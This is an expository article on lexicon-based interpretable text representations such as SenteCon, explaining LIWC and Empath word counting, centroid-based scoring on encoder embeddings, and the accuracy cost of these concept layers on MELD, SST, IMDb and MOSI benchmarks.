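# Lexicon-based interpretable text representations on top of language models, and their cost in accuracy

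## Word lexicons, text embeddings and what makes a representation readable

A word lexicon is a list that assigns words to one or more named categories, such as anger, family or work. Psychologists and social scientists use lexicons to turn a text into a row of numbers, one per category. They relate these numbers to something else they know about the text or its writer, such as a depression score, a star rating or whether a hotel review is genuine. Anyone can interpret the numbers because each belongs to a named category. Neural language models also turn texts into rows of numbers, which usually predict such outcomes better, but nobody can say what any single number stands for.

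Several methods now combine lexicons with language models. *SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) uses a language model to score whole sentences on a lexicon's categories, then predicts the outcome from those scores with a linear model. A concept layer is a vector of scores on named concepts that serves as the input to prediction. A lexicon-based concept layer takes its concepts from a word list. Two questions apply to all such layers: how much they reduce accuracy, and whether a score named "anger" still measures anger when a neural network computes it.

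### Counting words by category

Most of this work starts from a lexicon called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). In *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010) trace it to experiments in the 1980s in which people who wrote about emotional upheavals later showed better physical health. Judges rated the hundreds of resulting essays along several dimensions to find out which features of the writing were associated with improved health. LIWC grew out of that research as a quicker way to describe how people write.

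The program reads a text one word at a time, looks each word up in its dictionary and adds one to every category that lists the word. It then expresses each count as a percentage:

score of category *c* = 100 × (words in the text that belong to *c*) / (all words in the text)

In the five-word sentence "She cried about her job", the 2015 version of LIWC assigns "cried" to five categories (sadness, negative emotion, overall affect, verbs and past focus), so each of them scores 20. "Job" gives the work category 20 as well. "She" and "her" are both third-person singular pronouns, so that category scores 40. Most other categories, including anger and religion, score zero. A dictionary entry can also be a word stem, such as "hungr\*", which matches hungry, hungrier and hungriest.

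Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues (2015), in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*, put the dictionary at almost 6,400 words, stems and emoticons, while Lin and Morency count 6,548 words in 85 categories, 33 of them grammatical. Two to six human judges listed candidate words for each category, then four to eight judges considered how well each word fitted and kept it only if a majority agreed. The team also used about 181,000 text files to check whether words in the same category tend to occur together. These words do so less than questionnaire items would, which Pennebaker and colleagues attribute to writers moving on once they have said something.

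Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, describe LIWC as increasingly popular in psychology, partly because its categories are meant to show the psychological motives behind a person's wording. Depression research is a typical use. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) lists markers of depression that researchers have reported with LIWC and similar measures, including first-person singular pronouns, negative emotion and words about the body. However, the direction and stability of these markers vary with the people studied and the setting in which they speak or write.

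Extending a list like LIWC takes human labour, and many categories that a researcher might want, such as violence or social media, were missing from it. Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016), in *Empath*, automated most of the labour. Their tool relies on word vectors. They trained a small neural network on 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction to predict which words occur near which others, and in the process the network assigned each word a vector of 150 numbers. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

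cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products, and the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Empath's space, the nearest neighbours of "depressed" include "sad", with a similarity of 0.75, and "heartbroken", with 0.74.

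Empath builds a category by adding the vector of the category's name to the vectors of a few seed words, usually two to five, and collecting the words closest to the sum. For clothing, the seeds "shirt" and "hat" yield blazer, vest, sweater and blouse. Three crowd workers then rate each candidate, and Empath keeps a word if two of them find it at least weakly related to the category. Empath then counts words just as LIWC does. Fast and colleagues describe 200 ready-made categories, while Lin and Morency use 194, which cover 16,159 words.

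Empath's counts correlated with LIWC's at 0.906 on average across 12 shared categories, in a mixed collection of tweets, reviews, opinion posts and chapters of novels. This result makes Empath look slightly better than it is, because Fast and colleagues chose the seed words to approximate LIWC's categories. Two word-counting tools can also agree closely and both be wrong about what a text means.

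### What a count misses

Changing the example to "She never cried about her job" only lowers the sadness score from 20 to about 17, because the sentence is one word longer. LIWC counts "never" in its negation category, but it doesn't use the negation score to adjust the sadness score. "She laughed until she cried" also scores 20 for sadness. The 2015 dictionary lists "love" under both positive emotion and sexual words, so "I love ice cream" raises both scores.

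Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, measured how common such errors are in 1,000 Facebook posts that contained a word from LIWC's positive or negative emotion list. Three judges decided whether the word contributed to that emotion in its sentence. By majority vote it did in 70.4% of cases, under a lenient standard that accepted "happy" in "Happy New Year". One annotator sorted 100 of the failures by cause. Wrong word sense accounted for 38 and wrong part of speech for 15, as when "play" counted as positive emotion although it meant a theatre performance. Plain negation accounted for 16 ("don't be afraid to fail"). A few came from stems that matched too much, such as "numb\*", which counted every "number" as negative emotion.

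Schwartz and colleagues also report an earlier evaluation, by Bantum and Owen, of LIWC on posts to an internet support group for breast cancer. LIWC identified 88% of the emotional words, but only 31% of the words it flagged expressed the emotion in question. Both evaluations used dictionaries older than the 2015 one, but the counting method has stayed the same.

Words missing from the list cause the opposite error. Fast and colleagues give "paypal" for money and "selfie" for leisure as terms that an older lexicon needs to add. Longer lists help only up to a point, because people often convey a feeling without using a word for it. For example, most lists of sadness words would miss "She left the meeting to wipe her eyes."

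Gong, Shin and Poellabauer (2018), in *Improving LIWC Using Soft Word Matching*, proposed an early way to count words missing from a lexicon. As Lin and Morency describe the method, an unlisted word raises a category's weight if its vector is similar enough to that of any word in the category. With Empath's vectors and a threshold of 0.7, for instance, "heartbroken" would count towards a category that lists "depressed".

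*Dictionaries and distributions* (2018), by Garten and colleagues, had already dropped word counts. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024) describes the steps. Experts choose a short list of words for a concept, and a word-vector model supplies their vectors. The average of those vectors, the centroid, represents the concept, and the average of the word vectors in a document represents the document. The score is the cosine similarity between the two averages, so every text gets a score on every concept, even if it contains none of the listed words.

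Word vectors of this kind cannot reflect context, whatever threshold is used. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "cried" contributes the same thing to a sentence about grief as to one about laughter.

### Encoders and their embeddings

An encoder removes that limit. It is a transformer language model, a neural network in which each word's vector depends on the words around it, so "bright" gets different vectors in "a bright light" and "a bright student". Lin and Morency represent a whole text by averaging the vectors of its words and word fragments. This average is the text's embedding. According to *LDIR* (2025), embeddings usually have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, depending on the size of the model.

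A pre-trained encoder has been trained on a very large body of text but not on the task at hand, and researchers use it as its developers released it. A fine-tuned encoder has been trained further on the task's labels. If the task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, researchers train the encoder on labelled reviews, adjusting its weights so that its embeddings make the two kinds easier to separate. This changes each review's embedding and any category score computed from it.

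On top of the embedding sits a linear head, the final model that produces the prediction. For an embedding *e* with 768 numbers it computes

*ŷ* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*e*₇₆₈ + *b*

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For a choice among several classes there is one such sum per class, and the largest wins. An encoder with a linear head directly on its embedding is the black-box baseline against which researchers judge concept layers.

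The formula is easy to follow, and lexicons have long used it. *Lexica*, a collection of word lists from the World Well-Being Project (WWBP), includes one that estimates a writer's age. The estimate is the sum of each word's weight times its relative frequency, plus a constant. A reader can look up which words raise the estimate. The weights on an embedding are just as visible, but a reader can't interpret a large weight on, say, the 412th number, because that number has no name.

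Inspecting an embedding coordinate usually doesn't reveal a name for it either. Suppose we multiply every embedding *e* by a rotation matrix *Q* and rotate the head's weights *w* in the same way. Since (*Qw*) · (*Qe*) = *w* · *e*, every prediction stays the same, as does the cosine similarity between any two texts, but each coordinate is now a mixture of all the old ones. Predictions and similarities therefore give no reason to prefer one set of axes to another, and a property such as anger can lie along any direction, spread over hundreds of coordinates.

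The argument is not conclusive, since some operations inside a transformer act on one coordinate at a time, and some neurons appear to respond to a single concept. But Lin and Morency cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on neurons in BERT, a widely used encoder, where that appearance was spurious.

*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) divides research on this problem into analyzing existing embeddings and designing embeddings whose dimensions have a meaning from the start. Concept layers belong to the second group. They keep the linear head but change its inputs, so that each weight applies to a concept such as "anger" or "family" instead of an unlabeled position in a vector.

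Koh, Nguyen and colleagues studied the general form of this arrangement in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-specified concepts from the input, then predicts the outcome from those concept predictions alone, so a user can change one concept by hand and see how the predicted outcome changes. Koh and colleagues trained their models on examples with a label for every concept, such as knee x-rays on which radiologists had graded the bone spurs. A lexicon-based concept layer can work without such labels, in which case only the word list defines each concept's intended meaning.

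### Three claims behind the word "interpretable"

Researchers who call a concept layer interpretable may mean only that its dimensions have names, which is true by construction. A lexicon is one of several sources of names. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, build embeddings in which each dimension is the answer to a yes/no question. The sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health" becomes 1, 0, 1 when the questions are whether it is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research.

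A representation can be hard to read even when its dimensions have names. The system of Oda and colleagues has 13,914 questions at its most detailed level, and they treat the number that a person must check to understand a result as a separate burden. A named score can also come from an opaque calculation. LIWC reports four summary scores, for analytical thinking, clout, authenticity and emotional tone, which Pennebaker and colleagues describe as the only non-transparent part of its output.

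A stronger claim is that the scores match what people see in the text. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to humans. The natural way to test a concept layer for this is to have people rate how strongly a text expresses anger, family or work, and correlate their ratings with the layer's scores. "She never cried about her job" is a small failure of this test, and the Facebook posts that Schwartz and colleagues studied contain many more.

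The strongest claim is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. A linear head on named scores is transparent about how it combines them, since its prediction is their weighted sum, but the scores themselves may reflect more than their names suggest. An encoder computes the "anger" score, which may vary with much else in the text, including cues to the outcome that have nothing to do with anger (researchers call this information leakage). A large weight on "anger" then describes the arithmetic correctly but is misleading about what drives the prediction. Yeh and colleagues make the same point about LIWC in depression research, arguing that a readable feature name does not by itself show that a model uses the psychological construct it refers to.

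Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The system highlights words to explain its answers, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. Unfaithful explanations could do serious harm in court, where a judge who sees a forecast of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may rely on reasons that played no part in the forecast.

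For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, however carefully researchers collect them. They also make no exception for models considered interpretable by design. Attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each word when processing another, were once considered interpretable in this way, until several studies cast doubt on whether they explain a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful in every case, and instead ask for evidence of how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or kind of input.

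## How a lexicon becomes a layer on top of a language model

How much a reader can trust a score named "anger" depends partly on how the method computes it. SenteCon uses LIWC's word lists but does not count their words in the text. It represents each list as a single vector in the encoder's embedding space, then scores a text by the cosine similarity between that vector and the text's embedding.

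### From a word list to a prediction

Lin and Morency first run every word in a category through the encoder on its own, as if it were a one-word text. A category *c* with *m* words yields *m* embeddings, *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, and their average is the category's centroid:

centroid(*c*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ) / *m*

The encoder then embeds the text to be scored. If that embedding is *e*, the text's score on the category is

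*h* = cos(*e*, centroid(*c*))

Repeating this for all *k* categories gives the concept layer, a vector of *k* similarities. A linear head then predicts the outcome from this vector instead of from the embedding. The vector has 52 entries with the LIWC categories that Lin and Morency use, and 194 with Empath. The embedding has 768 entries with MPNet, the encoder in their main experiments.

Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose a negative-emotion list has two words, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a work list has two words, with embeddings (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The centroids are (0.9, 0.3) for negative emotion and (0.3, 0.9) for work, and both have length √0.9, or about 0.949. A text at (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, gets these scores:

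negative emotion: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) / 0.949 = 0.78 / 0.949 ≈ 0.82

work: (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.949 = 0.90 / 0.949 ≈ 0.95

A head for job stress with weights of 2 on negative emotion and 1 on work, and a constant of −2, would predict 2 × 0.82 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.59. The text's work score is below 1 even though its embedding is the same as the second work word's, because the centroid lies between the two work words.

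When all the embeddings have length 1, a SenteCon score is the text's average similarity to the category's words divided by the length of the category's centroid. The text's similarities to the two negative-emotion words are 0.6 and 0.96, which average 0.78, and dividing by the centroid's length raises this to 0.82. The centroid gets shorter as the words' embeddings point in more varied directions, so a category of loosely related words can score higher than one of closely related words even when the text is, on average, no closer to the loosely related ones.

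Raw scores are hard to compare across categories for this reason, and they also lack a natural zero. LIWC gives a text zero for religion if it contains no religious words. With Empath's categories and an MPNet encoder, "this is a test" scores a sensible 0.36 on writing, but it also scores 0.28 on ocean. Comparing texts within a category is safer. On ocean, for example, "what do you mean" scores only 0.18, lower than "this is a test". Users can build this comparison into the scores by standardizing each category, subtracting its mean over all the texts and dividing by its standard deviation.

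Lin and Morency give an informal justification for embedding single words. The encoder learned from a vast body of text, so they treat its vector for a word as a summary of the sentences that use the word. This reasoning is least convincing for words with several meanings. "Love", for instance, contributes the same vector to the centroids for positive emotion and for sexual words. Each centroid is also an unweighted average, so a rare word moves it as much as a common one.

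LIWC's hierarchy carries over into the centroids too. Pennebaker and colleagues count 1,393 entries under overall affect, nearly all of which also belong to positive emotion (620 entries) or negative emotion (744 entries). A word count for affect measures how emotional a text is, whether the emotion is positive or negative. The affect centroid is roughly the midpoint between words like "nice" and words like "nasty", so closeness to it does not necessarily measure how emotional a text is. Scores on nested categories such as sadness and negative emotion are also likely to rise and fall together. Shifting weight from one to the other then has little effect on the head's predictions, which makes any single weight harder to interpret.

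### Sentences in place of single words

SenteCon+ replaces the listed words with sentences from the task's domain. It takes a reference corpus of unlabelled text and assigns a sentence to a category if the sentence contains at least one of the category's words. Each category's centroid is the average embedding of its sentences. The scoring formula and the linear head stay the same.

The reference corpus is meant to capture how people use the words in a particular setting. LIWC lists "kill" under both anger and death, for example, but in a sitcom the word may occur mostly in jokes. Lin and Morency set aside part of each dataset as its reference corpus, ranging from 665 passages from opinion videos to 10,000 film reviews. The corpus apparently has to match the task closely. In classifying dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, reference corpora of telephone conversations, newspaper summaries and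 medical abstracts all led to lower accuracy than using no corpus.

SenteCon+ reintroduces word lookup when it builds the centroids. The stem "numb\*" that Schwartz and colleagues found in an older LIWC dictionary would put every sentence containing "number" in the negative-emotion average. Such mistakes matter less here than in a direct count, because one misplaced sentence is only a small part of an average over hundreds. A sentence can also belong to several categories. "She cried about her job" would enter the averages for both sadness and work, pulling the two centroids slightly closer.

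Small corpora are also a problem. LIWC has only 14 entries for fillers and 74 for death, so a few hundred sentences may contain very few matches for either category. If a category has no matches, *m* is zero and its centroid is undefined.

### Several centroids per category

A single average may represent a broad category poorly. Lin and Morency therefore include an option to divide a category's embeddings into clusters, using an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without any labels. Each cluster gets its own centroid, and the category's score is the largest of the text's similarities to them:

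*h* = max over clusters *p* of cos(*e*, centroid(*c*, *p*))

In the two-dimensional example, giving each negative-emotion word its own cluster raises the text's score from 0.82 to 0.96, which is its similarity to the nearer word. The work score rises from 0.95 to 1. With one cluster per word, the method resembles the soft word matching of Gong and colleagues, except that it compares the whole text with each listed word.

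Extra centroids make a score harder to explain because the clusters have no names. A reader who sees a high score for "drives" would have to inspect the words in the best-matching cluster to learn whether the text resembled "win" or "bully". Lin and Morency tried up to four centroids per category, found no substantial gain in accuracy, and concluded that one is usually enough.

### What changes when the encoder is fine-tuned

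The labels "pre-trained" and "fine-tuned" in SenteCon results refer to the encoder. Both versions use the same word list and a linear head trained on the task's labels. To fine-tune an encoder, Lin and Morency trained it for up to 15 passes through the task's data and kept the version with the lowest cross-validation loss, a measure of error on examples set aside during training. They used the fine-tuned encoder to embed each category's words or sentences and the texts to be scored.

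The centroids therefore move even though nobody has edited the lexicon. Suppose the second work word in the example often appears in complaints, and fine-tuning moves its embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.96, 0.28), close to the negative-emotion word at (1, 0). The work centroid becomes (0.48, 0.64). This centroid points in the same direction as the text at (0.6, 0.8), so the text's work score rises from 0.95 to 1. In practice, fine-tuning would also move the text's embedding.

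The encoder is trained only to predict the task's labels, and the lexicon is used only afterwards, so nothing in this training keeps "work" close to what people mean by work. Lin and Morency suggest that future versions could add a second training objective that rewards agreement with human ratings.

### Which LIWC categories remain

Of LIWC's 85 categories, Lin and Morency keep 52 that they describe as topical:

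| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Emotion | affect, positive emotion, negative emotion, anxiety, anger, sadness |
| Social life | social processes, family, friends, female references, male references |
| Thinking | cognitive processes, insight, causation, discrepancy, tentativeness, certainty, differentiation |
| Perception | perceptual processes, seeing, hearing, feeling |
| Biology | biological processes, body, health, sexual, ingestion |
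| Drives | drives, affiliation, achievement, power, reward, risk |
| Time orientation | past focus, present focus, future focus |
| Relativity | relativity, motion, space, time |
| Personal concerns | work, leisure, home, money, religion, death |
| Informal language | informal language, swearing, netspeak, assent, nonfluencies, fillers |

Some of these categories are only loosely topical. Nonfluencies, for example, are sounds such as "er" and "umm", and past focus includes words such as "did" and "talked".

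The other 33 are grammatical. Lin and Morency name 21, including pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, negations and quantifiers, and the remaining 12 correspond to LIWC's punctuation categories. They don't explain the choice, but a likely reason is that grammatical categories suit the method badly. Psychologists who study pronouns usually want to know how often a person says "I", but cosine similarity to the average of "I", "me" and "mine" doesn't measure frequency and may be high for any personal-sounding text.

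Some of the dropped words still appear in other categories. "Never" is on the certainty list and "hasn't" is on the differentiation list. The social category includes every personal pronoun except the first-person singular, so "I" and "me" are the pronouns most affected.

Those are the pronouns that depression researchers have studied most closely. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (2017) pooled 21 correlations covering 3,758 people and found an average correlation of 0.13. That accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression, so leaving these pronouns out may barely reduce a predictive model's accuracy. The link also may not hold for everyone. The Donders Institute's *The language of depression isn't universal* describes a study by Sunny Rai and colleagues in which higher depression scores were associated with more "I" words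 among White people but not among Black people.

The loss is more serious for researchers who study pronouns. The encoder's output may still reflect pronoun use, but no named score measures it, and it could affect a prediction only through categories such as "sadness" or "family". A simple remedy is to add LIWC's ordinary pronoun percentages to the concept layer as extra inputs to the head.

### Word sense and negation

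An encoder should help most with errors caused by reading words in isolation. Lin and Morency tested this on the ambiguous words "bright", "hard", "dull", "dark" and "cool". They collected sentences containing each word, labelled its meaning in each sentence, and computed SenteCon scores for the word in context. They compared these scores with those of three synonyms for each meaning. For instance, when "bright" meant shining, its scores should resemble those of "vivid" more than those of "clever".

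All five words were closer on average to synonyms of the correct meaning than to synonyms of the other. The similarities were 0.69 and 0.61 for "bright", and 0.42 and 0.29 for "cool". Context therefore affects the scores in the concept layer. However, the test covers only five words and compares whole vectors of scores, so it doesn't establish that any particular category score is right.

Negation is harder to handle, because SenteCon+ counts "She never cried about her job" as a sadness sentence simply for containing "cried". Lin and Morency acknowledge this, but they expect averaging to reduce most of the effect. Negated sentences are far less common than sentences without negation, so each centroid should stay close to the average of the latter. They extend the argument to ordinary SenteCon by treating a word's embedding as a summary of all the sentences that use it, most of which are not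 negated.

For example, suppose plain sadness sentences have the embedding (1, 0) and negated ones have (0, 1). If 5 of 100 sentences are negated, the centroid is (0.95, 0.05), and its similarity to a plain sentence is 0.999. If 2 of 5 are negated, the centroid is (0.6, 0.4), and the similarity falls to 0.83. Lin and Morency accordingly recommend SenteCon over SenteCon+ when the reference corpus is very small and the task depends heavily on how words combine.

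This protects the centroid, but a negated text's embedding must still differ from that of its plain counterpart in the right way, and encoders are often weak at this. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested all-mpnet-base-v2, a version of MPNet further trained on a billion sentence pairs. The model gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

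Truong and colleagues also tested retrieval with pairs of contrasting queries, each with its own matching document. A model passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, and the encoder passed 8.1% of the time. An encoder scores below chance on such a test if it tends to rank the same document first for both queries, regardless of what the queries negate.

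*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found that the same encoder did somewhat better on simple cases. When it had to choose between a paraphrase of a sentence and a copy with a negation added or removed, it chose the paraphrase 71.5% of the time (chance is 50%). On a harder test that combined negation with antonyms and had three options, it scored 31.3%, slightly below chance.

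None of these tests measured category scores. Embeddings with a similarity of 0.81 are still 36 degrees apart, so a sadness score could change substantially if the negation moves the text away from the sadness centroid. Lin and Morency report no separate test on negated sentences, so it is unclear how much "never" lowers a SenteCon score. But the encoder results do show that improving the centroid alone cannot solve the problem.

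Changing the encoder can help. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 to place each sentence closer to a hedged version ("I will probably go to school") and farther from a negated one. The similarity between "real" and "hoax" fell to 0.39, and success on the retrieval test rose to 40.6%. Sentiment classification also improved, but general document retrieval got worse.

Cao instead left the encoder unchanged and gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, this raised the encoder's score on the harder test from about 32% to 45%. The best larger encoder Cao tested, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, scored 82% without reweighting. SenteCon needs only an embedding for each word and text, so any of these encoders could replace MPNet.

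### The released package

Lin and Morency released SenteCon as a Python package. A user chooses a lexicon and an encoder, passes in a list of texts, and gets back a table with one row per text and one column per category. Empath works immediately with two encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and the smaller MiniLM. LIWC works with these two and with versions of DistilRoBERTa, BERT and RoBERTa, but its dictionary is proprietary, so users have to buy it and supply the file path.

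The package covers less than the paper. It includes only pre-trained encoders, and its developers list SenteCon+ and support for custom encoders as planned features. Using fine-tuned encoders or domain-specific centroids requires the separate code for the paper's experiments. PyPI, the Python package index, lists version 0.1.9 without a project description.

The concept layer has uses beyond prediction. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, used it to estimate the effect of one feature of a text while adjusting for the rest of the text. A full embedding represents the rest in detail, but the feature's presence can be predicted from it almost perfectly, which leaves few comparable texts with and without the feature. Word counts avoid this problem but miss context, so they expected SenteCon to be a useful compromise.

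They tried it on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had already measured the difference in effect. Of the representations they compared, SenteCon with Empath's categories gave the estimate closest to the trial's result, and MiniLM's embedding was a close second. The evidence is weak, however, because every representation's confidence interval included both the trial's result and no effect.

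## Accuracy on benchmark tasks, before and after fine-tuning

Lin and Morency claim in their abstract that SenteCon offers interpretability "at little to no cost to predictive performance". Their results support this for a fine-tuned encoder. With a pre-trained encoder, the concept layer usually predicts worse than a linear head on the same embedding, and much worse than a fine-tuned encoder. This matters because the pre-trained version's scores agree better with readers' judgements.

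### Tasks and baselines

Lin and Morency used four public datasets. MELD contains lines of dialogue from *Friends*. Each line has an emotion label, such as anger, fear or neutral, and a sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral), so the dataset provides two tasks. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews. In both, the task is to classify the text as favourable or unfavourable. MOSI contains transcribed clips of people giving opinions on YouTube, each rated by how positive or negative it is.

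| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Reference corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 9,989 | 2,610 | 1,109 |
| SST | 6,920 | 1,821 | 872 |
| IMDb | 25,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| MOSI | 1,034 | 500 | 665 |

The measure on MELD, SST and IMDb is accuracy, the percentage of test texts that a model labels correctly. MOSI ratings are numbers, so the measure there is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the ratings from their mean)

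A perfect model scores 1. Always predicting the mean scores 0, and a model that does worse than this has a negative R².

Fine-tuning adjusts all 109 million parameters of MPNet, the main encoder. The linear head has far fewer parameters. For each class, it has 53 when its input is SenteCon's LIWC scores (52 weights and a constant) and 769 when its input is MPNet's full embedding. Lin and Morency treat MPNet with a linear head as a reasonable upper bound for interpretable methods, and did not expect SenteCon to beat it.

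Three simpler baselines are at the other end of the scale. The first always guesses the most common label or, on MOSI, the mean rating. The second counts the words in each lexicon category. The third uses Gong and colleagues' soft matching of unlisted words, which Lin and Morency extended from LIWC to Empath. The LIWC counts appear to cover only the 52 topical categories, which would leave out negations and pronouns, so counts from all of LIWC might give better results.

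### The main results

The figures for MOSI are R², and all the others are percentages.

| Input to the linear head | MELD emotion | MELD sentiment | SST | IMDb | MOSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (commonest label or mean) | 48.1 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 50.0 | −0.001 |
| LIWC counts | 46.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 0.202 |
| LIWC soft matching | 47.5 | 49.4 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 0.270 |
| Empath counts | 39.7 | 44.4 | 63.4 | 74.9 | far below 0 |
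| Empath soft matching | 46.0 | 50.8 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 0.222 |
| **Pre-trained encoder** | | | | | |
| SenteCon, LIWC | 47.7 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 0.505 |
| SenteCon+, LIWC | 54.6 | 61.6 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 0.487 |
| SenteCon, Empath | 51.5 | 59.2 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 0.450 |
| SenteCon+, Empath | 52.4 | 60.4 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 0.468 |
| MPNet embedding | 58.9 | 65.0 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.482 |
| **Fine-tuned encoder** | | | | | |
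| SenteCon, LIWC | 57.2 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 0.672 |
| SenteCon+, LIWC | 59.9 | 68.1 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 0.673 |
| SenteCon, Empath | 56.3 | 67.3 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 0.709 |
| SenteCon+, Empath | 59.3 | 68.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 0.702 |
| MPNet embedding | 59.8 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 0.694 |

Even the pre-trained version is much more accurate than counting words. On SST, accuracy rises from 67.8% with LIWC counts to 88.0% with SenteCon+. Soft matching alone reaches 78.7%, so about half of the improvement doesn't require a transformer. The rest may not all come from reading words in context, because MPNet was also trained on far more text than the older word vectors were. On IMDb, soft matching with Empath (85.1%) is more accurate than plain SenteCon with LIWC (84.2%).

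MELD emotion is much harder for these methods. Nearly half of the test lines are neutral, so always predicting "neutral" gives 48.1% accuracy. Word counting and soft matching score below this with both lexicons, and so does plain SenteCon with LIWC and a pre-trained encoder, at 47.7%. The 52 scores therefore gave the head no gain in accuracy over always predicting "neutral". This version of SenteCon leads soft matching with LIWC by 0.2 points, or about five lines of dialogue, although Lin and Morency write that SenteCon is substantially more accurate than the word-based methods on every classification task.

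Accuracy on MELD also depends little on the rarer emotions. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on a newer emotion recognition system, reports that only 50 test lines express fear and 208 express sadness. A model could misclassify every fearful line and lose less than 2 points of accuracy. Lin and Morency do not report scores for each emotion, so it is unclear which emotions account for the concept layer's errors.

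### How precise the figures are

Lin and Morency's accuracy tables give no confidence intervals, but the sizes of the test sets allow a rough estimate. A model with accuracy *p* on *n* test texts has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of the fine-tuned MPNet's accuracy on MELD emotion is √(0.598 × 0.402 / 2,610), or about 1 percentage point. It is about 0.6 points on SST and 0.2 on IMDb. For MOSI's R², a standard approximation gives 0.02 to 0.03.

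If two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 1.4 points on MELD, 0.8 to 1 on SST and 0.3 to 0.4 on IMDb. These figures are probably too large, because models built on the same encoder are likely to fail on many of the same texts. An exact calculation requires the number of texts that only one of the two models gets right, which the paper does not report.

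The accuracy of fine-tuned models also varies from one training run to the next. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa-large three times, each time on a different sample of 8,192 labelled texts. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.34 points on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, and 0.15 points on IMDb. Differences of one or two tenths of a point in Lin and Morency's results therefore mean very little.

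### What the concept layer costs

The following table shows the change in accuracy for SenteCon+ with LIWC, in percentage points (R² for MOSI).

| Comparison | MELD emotion | MELD sentiment | SST | IMDb | MOSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained layer against pre-trained MPNet | −4.3 | −3.4 | −1.5 | −2.9 | +0.005 |
| Fine-tuned layer against fine-tuned MPNet | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.021 |
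| Pre-trained layer against fine-tuned MPNet | −5.2 | −6.2 | −5.4 | −8.8 | −0.207 |

When both encoders are pre-trained, the concept layer lowers accuracy on all four classification tasks. The losses on MELD and IMDb are unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.5-point loss on SST could be sampling error. On MELD emotion, accuracy is 10.8 points above guessing with the full embedding and 6.5 points above guessing with SenteCon+, so the layer loses about 40% of the embedding's gain.

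The lexicon affects how much accuracy is lost on each task. With Empath's 194 categories, SenteCon+ is only 0.6 points below MPNet on SST and 0.9 on IMDb, but 6.5 below on MELD emotion. Plain SenteCon with LIWC does worst, losing 11.2 points on MELD emotion and 5.0 on IMDb. Using sentences from the task's domain helps LIWC much more than Empath, raising accuracy on MELD emotion by 6.9 points with LIWC and 0.9 with Empath.

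On MOSI, plain SenteCon with LIWC (0.505) beats the black-box embedding (0.482), but this may be because the embedding baseline is unusually weak on this task. With 768 inputs and only 1,034 training texts, a linear head can easily fit patterns that don't hold in new texts, and a layer of 52 scores reduces this risk. Penalizing large weights in the head might have raised the baseline's score. Overfitting may also explain why Empath counts have a strongly negative R² on MOSI, since they supply 194 inputs, many of them zero for a short clip.

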